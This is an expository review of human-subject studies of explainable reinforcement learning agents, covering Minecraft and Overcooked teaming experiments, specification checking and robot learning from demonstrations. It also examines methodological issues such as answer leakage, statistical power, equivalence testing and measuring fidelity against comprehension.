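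The language model relies on a document that describes the mission and how the agent makes decisions. If the description is accurate, the model can connect the unnecessary chopping to a rule the agent follows. Otherwise, it could only offer a plausible reason, as the Frogger rationale generator did. A review with such a tool therefore still needs step 5, where the assessor compares the explanation with what the agent did.

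## Working beside an agent that explains itself

Someone reviewing a recorded decision can study a diagram explaining it for as long as they like. In live teamwork, the game continues while the person reads, and the agent may be doing something else by the time they finish. An explanation therefore helps the team only if it improves coordination enough to save more time than it takes to read. For example, a person who learns that the agent is fetching wood can fetch stone instead.

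### Building a house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues tested this in the video game Minecraft in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022, first presented at a conference in 2021). A person and an agent worked together on a house that needed nearly 90 pieces of wood, stone and fencing. Only the person could build. The agent gathered materials, made planks and tools, and left its surplus in a shared chest. The person couldn't send the agent messages.

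The agent did not learn its policy by reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote it by hand as small decision trees, each with two levels of checks and four possible outcomes. One tree guessed whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and another used the guess to choose the agent's next action. Everyone could see the agent's view of the game next to their own. The researchers compared three displays:

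- No explanation showed only the two views of the game.
- Status messages added a short phrase for the current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood".
- The decision tree showed the agent's rules, with the path to the current action highlighted.

The first experiment measured situational awareness, or how well people knew what was going on, what it meant and what would happen next. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, and the game stopped every two minutes for questions. People answered questions about the current state of the game about equally well with all three displays. Both explanations helped people understand how the agent was making decisions, and the tree helped more than the status messages. Only the tree significantly improved answers about what the agent would do next or under different conditions.

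The tree had an advantage in this test because some questions were about which facts the agent considered or what it would do if those facts changed, and the tree shows this information. The participants also weren't playing, so they could give the display their full attention.

### Faster novices and slower experts

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience each built the house alone, then once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they would work with three different agents, but all three ran the same program. Half of the participants saw explanations of the agent's own actions only, and the other half also saw its guess about what the participant was doing.

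The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 13 slower builders ("novices") and 17 faster ones ("experts"). Novices finished significantly sooner with status messages than with the tree or no explanation. The tree did not help them significantly more than no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display showed the agent's guess about them as well as its own policy.

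The same message can help one person and delay another. Suppose, for example, that a player looks at the display 60 times, and each look takes one second for a status message and four for a tree. Reading takes one minute in total with the messages and four with the tree. If either display saves a novice three minutes of unnecessary trips, the novice finishes two minutes sooner with the messages and one minute later with the tree. An expert who can already guess most of the agent's actions might save only half a minute, and so would finish later with either one.

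Paleja and colleagues explain the experts' result in much the same way. They had made the agent cooperative, so it may already have behaved as experts expected. This is plausible, but they didn't measure situational awareness during the builds, because the questions would have interrupted the work. Nobody knows how much the experts read or whether reading helped them understand the agent.

The evidence for the experts' loss is also weaker than that for the novices' gain. The test statistic for experts corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, compared with about 0.02 for the overall difference between displays among novices. The researchers split participants into novices and experts after looking at the data, although they based the split on the solo builds and not on the results with the agent. The main text gives no building times, so the practical size of either effect is unclear.

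The ratings did not reflect the difference between the groups. Participants as a whole rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the agent without explanations, although both ran the same program and the experts had worked more slowly with explanations. According to the paper's discussion, all users also found the agent with the tree more trustworthy, but the results support this only for people who saw the agent's own policy without its guess about them.

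### An agent that announces its next task

The Minecraft result leaves open what happens when the explanation comes from a learned policy. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. The game is a common test of human-agent teamwork, and *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) also used it, with a tree-based policy that people could read and change.

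The agent's policy has two levels. A "Manager" chooses one of 12 tasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a "Worker" makes the individual moves. The Manager learned by playing with a copy of itself. Its choice of task is a step in the agent's computation, so a message reporting the current task is faithful to how the agent decides what to do, unlike a rationale that imitates human speech.

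The Manager chooses again at every time step, ten times a second. In a pilot with eight students, reporting every choice overwhelmed people. The final system sent a message only in certain situations, such as when the person was in the way or the agent switched to a new task, and never more than once every six seconds. An 80-second game could therefore have at most 14 messages, compared with about 800 choices.

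Each of the 38 participants played four games. One group received no messages, one read messages at the bottom of the screen, and one heard a computer voice speak them.

| | No messages | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Taken together, the two groups that received messages scored about 11 points lower than the control group, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.136). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 25 points worse to 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives little support for a substantial benefit, but doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

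In a study this small, finding no significant effect is weak evidence against a moderate one. If messages changed scores by half a standard deviation, a comparison of 14 people with 24 would miss the effect about seven times in ten. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that they could reliably detect only large effects, and they call the study exploratory.

They also suggest that messages may help people adapt to the agent, because the groups with messages improved faster. This difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087), and it may reflect a worse start. If the average scores cover all four games, the fitted lines rise from about 118 to 132 points for the control group and from about 100 to 128 for the groups with messages. People with messages would then have been catching up after a slow first game rather than learning to play better than the control group.

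### Why a spoken message could weaken the bond

The clearest result was the weaker bond in the audio group. It remained significant after a correction for testing 13 scales (p = 0.003, threshold 0.0038). The text group's rating did not differ significantly from the control group's.

Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made the agent seem like a partner whose stated intentions were commitments. But the Manager has no plan that lasts beyond the current step. The agent can announce that it is going to fetch an onion, turn towards a plate a tenth of a second later, and say nothing about the change for another six seconds. One participant in the text group noticed that, in the last two games, the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another. Several others in that group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, whereas the audio group's spoken messages were hard to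 miss.

The messages, like the tank agent's reward bars, accurately reflected the agent's computation but predicted poorly what would happen. Phrases such as "Now I'll" made this worse because they sound like promises. "I'm currently choosing" would have been more accurate, though less useful to someone deciding what to do next.

This reading fits the comments, but the experiment didn't test it. Only 10 people heard the voice, and its quality depended on their browser, so some may have disliked how it sounded. The researchers argue that distraction can't explain the result because workload ratings were similar for text and audio, but comparing 14 people with 10 could easily miss a moderate difference. A better test would use the same voice with two agents, one that can change tasks at any moment and one that finishes each task it announces.

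Fernandes and Sardinha would rather change the agent than remove its messages. They propose a Manager that commits to tasks for longer and a model of what the human teammate is trying to do. They also note that most participants were experienced gamers, which might explain why the messages didn't help. This explanation would agree with the Minecraft result, but the study had too few inexperienced players to test it.

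### Checking the rules before the robot starts

If reading during a task is too demanding, people could study the agent's rules beforehand. Researchers often call a policy interpretable because it is made of explicit rules. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could use such rules to check a robot's behaviour when they did not also have to act.

Sixty-two people examined specifications for a team of blue robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always or eventually within given time limits. The blue team had to avoid the red robots, reach a flag and bring it home. A specification was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win.

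For example, a specification might require blue to stay at least two squares from every red robot and reach the flag within 30 steps. Blue could obey both rules by walking to the flag and staying there, but it wouldn't win. The specification is therefore invalid, even though some plans that obey it would win. A person who imagines one of the winning plans and stops looking will miss the problem.

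Each participant judged 30 specifications as valid, impossible for any plan to satisfy, or allowing blue to lose. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. This pattern is dangerous in a safety check, whose main purpose is to find the plans that fail.

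Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English version. Unfamiliar notation therefore wasn't the only difficulty. More complex specifications weren't significantly harder, but all the specifications in the study were fairly short.

People who were more familiar with formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 who rated their familiarity highly were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be much use.

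These results don't show what training would achieve, because Siu and colleagues compared people with different backgrounds instead of training some of them. Earlier research they review found that years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did, and that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. They suggest borrowing from auditing and quality assurance, where people practise looking for broken rules. Participants in this study had only a few practice questions for a task new to all of them.

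The results don't contradict the Minecraft finding that a tree helped people understand the agent. The Minecraft participants mostly had to follow a highlighted path or work out what a small change would do, while people in the capture the flag study had to consider every plan the rules allowed. A policy can be easy to read one decision at a time and still be very hard to check as a whole. Researchers who claim that rules are interpretable rarely distinguish these two tasks or test their claims on people. Siu and colleagues searched for papers on temporal logic and found 25 that made such claims, none of which had been tested on anyone other than the researchers who made them.

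### Telling a teacher what the robot failed to learn

A robot can also use an explanation to get better information from the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learned from demonstrations how to carry a mug. People moved the arm by hand, and the program used their movements to infer the reward they seemed to want.

Someone demonstrating the task may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and pay little attention to its distance from a laptop. That distance then varies a lot between demonstrations, but it would also vary if the person didn't care about the laptop. The researchers' model of demonstrations shows why the program can't tell these cases apart:

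probability of a movement ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much that feature matters to the person, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, so is their product, and the feature has no influence on the movement. Asking the person to focus on the laptop should make βᵢ high, so the new demonstrations can reveal θᵢ.

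Twelve people responded to three kinds of request, which the experimenter read out for the robot. In the first, the robot asked for a demonstration and gave no guidance. In the second, it showed how it would currently do the task before asking. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked the person to focus on it. The named feature was always the right one, so the experiment tested the explanation but not the robot's ability to identify what it didn't know.

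Only the request that named the feature improved the learned reward on average. The improvement was 0.021, where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test movements. The reward got worse by 0.018 after unguided requests and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. Both differed significantly from the request that named the feature (p < 0.001).

Those figures compare different ways of learning as well as different requests. When the robot had named a feature, the program gave that feature more weight in the new demonstrations and the others less. It didn't do this for the other requests, because there was no basis for assuming which feature people had focused on. Without the weighting, the reward after the request that named a feature also got worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant.

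The main benefit may therefore have come from how the program interpreted the demonstrations, rather than from people giving clearly better ones. Merker and colleagues argue that this is still a benefit of the explanation, since only an explicit request justifies the weighting. That is reasonable for the system as a whole, but it is weaker support for their conclusion that people gave more informative demonstrations.

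Naming the feature in the request changed what people tried to do. Most said they had emphasised that feature, while those who had watched the robot's attempt often picked the wrong one. But the wording was ambiguous, so the demonstrations conflicted. Some people thought they should show a safe working distance from the laptop, and others moved the mug as far away as they could. Workload didn't differ significantly between the requests, and only five of the 12 participants preferred the one that named the feature.

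### Being informed and being asked

A status message leaves the person to work out what to do. A player who hears that the agent is trying to serve soup must notice that they are blocking its path and then decide to move. One Overcooked participant suggested that the agent say "Get out the way" instead. A request like this saves the person a step of reasoning, but the agent has to track what the person is doing and work out what would help.

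The robot-arm study similarly compared watching the robot's attempt with being given a named feature. Watching the attempt showed people how the robot behaved, but they had to find the fault themselves. With the named feature, they knew where to direct their effort. Some people still liked having a concrete movement to correct, so the two could work well together, though the study didn't test the combination.

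In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same team then asked less of people, who chose between two simulated movements instead of demonstrating one. Twelve participants answered ten such questions for each of two tasks in each of four conditions. The program either concentrated its questions on the feature it had failed to learn or started from everything it had inferred from the earlier demonstrations, including its mistakes. Each version came with or without an explanation of which feature to focus on.

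Explanations and better-targeted questions each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002 for the interaction). People also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload when they had explanations. This is better evidence for asking something specific than the demonstration study, because the design separates the choice of question from the explanation. As before, though, the explanation also changed how the program interpreted people's answers, so the effect doesn't come only from better answers.

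A person answering a narrow request may leave out something they know. In simulations where the program had failed to learn one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later declined. The answers showed how people felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this on people.

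A request also depends more on the robot's diagnosis than a status message does. Both robot studies with people gave the program the correct diagnosis. In the simulations, the program sometimes mistook a feature it had learned well for one it had missed. It then discarded what it knew about that feature and performed worse until new answers replaced the lost information. Outside an experiment, a wrong diagnosis like this would lead people to answer unnecessary questions, and they would have no easy way to notice.

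## Weaknesses in how the studies are done

Researchers propose far more ways to explain reinforcement learning agents than they test on people. Milani, Topin and colleagues found user studies in 16 of the 74 papers (22%) in their 2024 survey. Saulières gives a newer count of 55 out of 238 papers (23%) in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The newer count may be a mistake, because the survey gives the same numbers for papers that compare explanation methods. If it is right, the number of user studies has grown, but their share of the literature has stayed about the same.

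In explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). The search relied on terms such as "user experiments", so it probably missed some studies.

User studies are often done to support a new method. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps from 52 publications on AI in general. In about half of the publications, the study was an add-on to evaluate a technical innovation. In such studies, the people who want the method to succeed also choose the task, the comparison and the test cases.

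### Ratings in place of performance

Many studies take their rating questions from Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 paper on measuring explainable AI. Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers often apply its recommendations without a grounding in survey design, which can bias the results. Ratings may also depend on who answers and how the questions are worded, so another team may not get the same result.

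Some studies ask participants questions they don't have enough information to answer. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people rated explanations on seven qualities, including completeness and reliability. Someone who knows the agent only through its explanation can't tell what the explanation left out, so a high rating for completeness means only that the explanation seemed complete. The study also counted correct answers to questions about the agents' behaviour, which the researchers could compare with the ratings.

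Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings alongside an objective score and checking whether the two agree. In the goal-identification study, this comparison showed that participants were confident but not accurate.

### What next-action prediction measures

Objective scores, such as how often participants correctly predict the agent's next move, can also mislead. A Pac-Man agent halfway along a corridor usually keeps going. If it does so in 70% of the test states, a participant who always predicts this scores 70%, while random guessing among four directions scores about 25%. Researchers should compare participants' scores with what the best fixed answer would score, as well as with chance. They can also include states where the agent does something a sensible player wouldn't expect.

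Another problem is answer leakage, where the explanation contains the answer to the test question. Qian and colleagues showed participants a decision tree and asked them to work out which action it would choose. This tests whether people can follow a tree, which they could do without remembering anything about the agent afterwards. Researchers can avoid leakage by removing the explanation before the test and using new states, as Madumal and colleagues did with StarCraft II.

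Even without leakage, predicting one move is a weak test of whether someone understands the agent's long-term aims. A person who predicts each move correctly 90% of the time has a 12% chance of predicting 20 moves in a row (0.9²⁰), if the errors are independent, but may still know exactly where the agent is heading. A question about the agent's goal would test that understanding more directly.

### Averages over unlike situations

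An average can also hide opposite effects, as may have happened across the decisions in the tank game. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 40% to 60% in states where the agent does something unexpected, but lowers it from 90% to 70% where the move is obvious. If half of the test states are of each kind, people with and without the explanation both average 65%, and the researchers would find no difference.

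Researchers can fix this by classifying the states by difficulty before the experiment and testing whether the effect differs between the classes. If they classified the states afterwards by how well the control group did, some would look difficult only because the control group guessed badly, and the explanation would appear to help there even if it did nothing.

### Controls with less information

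The StarCraft control group may have made worse predictions partly because it knew less about the game. The amount of information can matter even when both groups receive an explanation. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* compared complete descriptions of a policy with contrastive ones, which describe it by reference to a policy people already know. Complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. A study that compares a short contrastive explanation with a long complete one therefore can't separate the effect of explanation type from the effect of size.

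Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition without explanations. Another group could receive the same amount of explanation, but taken from other states. If that group does as well as the group given the real explanations, the benefit came from something other than the reasons for the particular decision.

### Agents, flaws and states chosen by the researchers

Olson and colleagues had good reasons for choosing a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its ship, but the flaw also suited their method. The choice of test states can matter as much as the choice of agent. Gajcin and Dusparic used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to pick both the states participants studied and the ones they were tested on, so their accuracy figures apply to decisive moments. People might do better or worse on ordinary ones.

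The choice of test cases can also work against the new method. For its motorway crash study, *ACTER* used crashes that only one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented. This made answers easy to score but may have made the task unusually hard, since drivers can often avoid a crash in several ways.

In a fairer test, one group of researchers would train the agents and plant the flaws, and another would produce the explanations without knowing what the flaws are. The states could be a random sample from the agent's play, plus a separate set of rare or dangerous states. Testing several agents per flaw would also help, because adding participants can't show whether a result holds for another agent.

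### Students and crowd workers

Debugging is a common reason for explaining agents, and developers usually do it, but the participants in these studies usually aren't developers. The 116 people in the multi-agent study came from university mailing lists, and 76 of them were aged 18 to 24. Towers and colleagues recruited people online who had at least finished secondary school and paid them £5 for a survey that typically took 14 minutes.

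Developers might do better than the public with a chart of expected rewards because they know what a reward is. But they might gain less from any explanation, since they can look up the reward settings or run the agent again. Studies of the public could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much explanations help developers.

Towers and colleagues tried to predict participants' accuracy from their age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI and Ms. Pac-Man. These characteristics accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.221), and the researchers concluded that none of them predicted performance. That conclusion is too firm, because the paper doesn't give the number of terms in the model. With 100 people, each term accounts for about 1% of the variation by chance. If the model had 20 terms, 22% would be close to what chance alone produces, but if it had ten, 22% would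 suggest that some characteristic mattered.

Studies with developers tend to be small because developers are hard to recruit. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* had 14 participants: seven developers of reinforcement learning models and seven users of those models. A group that small can still provide useful evidence if each person answers many questions with and without the explanation. Researchers who can recruit only students could at least limit their claims to people like those students.

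### Small groups and many comparisons

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is approximately:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The 2.80 used below is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% power. For two groups of 30, d is 2.80 × √(2/30), or 0.72. For groups of 14 and 10, it is 2.80 × √(1/14 + 1/10), or 1.16. More exact calculations give 0.74 and 1.21.

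If prediction scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study with two groups of 30 can reliably detect a difference of about 15 points, and one with groups of 14 and 10 can detect a difference of about 24. Many explanations could be useful with smaller effects than these. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or 10 points, with 80% power takes about 64 people per group.

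Fernandes and Sardinha tested whether spoken messages take less mental effort than written ones, with 14 people in the text group and 10 in the audio group. If speech reduced effort by half a standard deviation, a comparison of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With groups of 14 and 10, the observed difference must be at least 0.86 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by more than 70%. The finding of a weaker bond in the audio group had to meet an even stricter threshold, so the true difference is probably smaller than the observed one.

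That threshold was stricter because the researchers tested 13 rating scales. If none of the scales had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of at least one significant result at the usual threshold. A Bonferroni correction prevents this but makes real effects harder to find. With 13 tests and two groups of 30, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect rises from 0.74 to about 1.0. Choosing one main measure in advance avoids much of this loss.

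### When a difference isn't significant

A non-significant result means the data are reasonably compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a useful or harmful effect, especially in a small study.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a benefit of that size and one to rule out a harm. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between that harm and that benefit.

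In the Overcooked study, the 90% interval for the effect of messages runs from about 23 points worse to 1 point better. If 10 points is the smallest difference that matters, the data rule out a worthwhile benefit but not a serious loss. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore reasonably conclude that the messages brought no immediate benefit, but the data don't show that the messages had no effect.

The Pac-Man experiment that compared saliency maps with screenshots comes closer to showing equivalence. Its 90% interval runs from about 5 percentage points in favour of screenshots to 8 in favour of maps, so it would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 10 points but not one with a limit of 5. Researchers need to set the limit before they see the data, because afterwards they could choose one that the result passes.

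Equivalence tests need large samples too. To rule out effects of half a standard deviation or more with 80% power, a study needs about 70 people per group, even if the true effect is zero.

### Objective measures for debugging and teamwork

Gyevnar and Towers propose objective measures for debugging and teamwork, and illustrate them with a small game in which an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. In the teamwork examples, a person can control a farmer.

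| Use | Measure | Example | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next action | Will the soldier go north or attack? | Can be easy to guess, hard to use with many possible actions, says little about the long term |
| Debugging | Goal | Does it want to protect the farmer or die quickly? | Needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
| Debugging | Sub-goal | Is it heading for the bridge or the skeletons' cave? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
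| Debugging | Counterfactual | Which change to the map would alter its move? | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
| Teamwork | Task completion | How much do farmer and soldier achieve? | Teams can do well without an explanation |
| Teamwork | Conflict | How often do they get in each other's way? | Difficult to measure |
| Both | Time taken | How long does an answer or a task take? | Very noisy, and in teamwork not necessarily related to how well an explanation works |

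Leakage also affects measures other than the next-action measure. For example, a counterfactual question is too easy for people who have just seen a counterfactual state. Asking about sub-goals avoids some of this leakage, but researchers may have to label the sub-goals by hand, and two people could label the same stretch of play differently.

In their paper, Gyevnar and Towers argue for measuring whether explanations are "actionable", meaning that they can change what people do. That definition is too broad by itself, because a false explanation can do this too. But most of their measures have a right answer or a score, so researchers can use them to tell whether the change was an improvement. They didn't test the measures on people there, but the later goal-identification study tried out the goal measure.

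### Should tests of faithfulness come first?

Some user studies may be run too early. People can find an explanation convincing without being able to tell whether it is true, as the Frogger ratings showed. Researchers who revise explanations based on what people like may make them more persuasive but no more accurate. The 2022 *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by Milani and colleagues warns that plausible but invalid reasons may increase trust even though they don't reflect how the agent decides. On this view, researchers should first check explanations by computer and show people only those that pass.

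Computational tests are also easy to repeat over thousands of states. Saulières describes one by Wäldchen and colleagues that doesn't depend on participants' preferences. An agent plays Connect Four but sees only the squares that an explanation marks as important. If the agent still wins, the marked squares must contain much of the information it needs.

A faithful explanation still fails if nobody understands it. A complete list of a network's weights describes the agent perfectly but would not help anyone predict a move. The unlabelled Q-values in the robot study had the same weakness. Saulières argues that every method should have at least one user study, because people are the ones who use the explanations.

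When the computational test is reliable, it makes sense to run it first so that participants don't study explanations already known to be false. But the tests for saliency maps gave different rankings depending on how researchers masked the screen, so passing one doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Researchers also often stop after the computational test. Gyevnar and Towers describe an overwhelming preference in the field for measuring fidelity and task performance.

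### Measuring both in one study

A single experiment can measure whether explanations are true and whether people understand them. Suppose Pac-Man turns left, and the explanation is that he did so to avoid a ghost. The study could work as follows:

1. The researchers derive a prediction from the explanation, such as that Pac-Man would not turn left if the ghost were gone.
2. They remove the ghost and run the agent. The share of explanations whose predictions come true is the fidelity, F.
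3. Participants read the explanation and say whether Pac-Man would still turn left without the ghost. A control group answers the same question without an explanation.
4. The researchers mark each answer twice. The share that matches what the explanation implies is the comprehension, C, and the share that matches what the agent did is the accuracy, A.

For yes-or-no questions like this one, and if people follow true and false explanations equally often, the three numbers have a simple relationship:

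A = C × F + (1 − C) × (1 − F)

People can be right because they follow a true explanation, or by accident because they don't follow a false one. If people follow 90% of the explanations but only 60% are true, accuracy is 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%. Accuracy is also 58% if 90% are true but people follow only 60%. Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish these cases, although the first needs a better method of producing explanations and the second needs a clearer way of presenting them.

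Participants could also rate each explanation. If they rated the false ones as highly as the true ones, their ratings would not indicate fidelity. To prevent leakage, the question should follow from the explanation without repeating it. A counterfactual image of the maze without the ghost would therefore need a different question. The researchers would have to correct any false explanations at the end.

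### Preregistration, replication and shared benchmarks

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder for researchers to choose a favourable comparison afterwards and lets readers see which predictions failed. Both *GANterfactual-RL* and Hilpert and colleagues preregistered their studies.

Some teams, including Amitai and colleagues and Ehsan and colleagues, have repeated parts of their own work. Gajcin and Dusparic adapted the set-up of the *GANterfactual-RL* study but changed the game and compared a new method with the old one. Fernandes and Sardinha built on the Minecraft study with a different game, a learned policy and other participants. Such follow-ups can show that a finding holds under new conditions, but when the results differ, it is hard to know whether the original finding was wrong or one of the changes caused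 the difference.

An exact replication needs the original materials. Towers and colleagues have published their agents, videos, explanation code and anonymised answers, so another team could rerun the survey with better instructions or add a new explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) collects links to open-source code for many methods, which makes them easier to compare.

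Some shared tests already exist. Saulières lists three evaluation tasks in StarCraft II and a benchmark that measures the fidelity, stability and computing time of explanations that rank the importance of features. Pierson and colleagues compared several policy explanations in one user study, including HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps, and graphs of the agent's behaviour. Researchers studying teamwork can use Overcooked as a common game, but it doesn't provide a shared set of questions about explanations.

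Gyevnar and Towers say the lack of standard benchmarks makes results hard to compare, even when researchers use objective measures. They suggest a public competition in an environment more complex than a small grid. A benchmark for user studies would need fixed agents, test states, questions and instructions, and scores from people who saw no explanation. It would also need some agents and flaws that the designers of new methods hadn't seen, so that they couldn't tune their explanations to the test.
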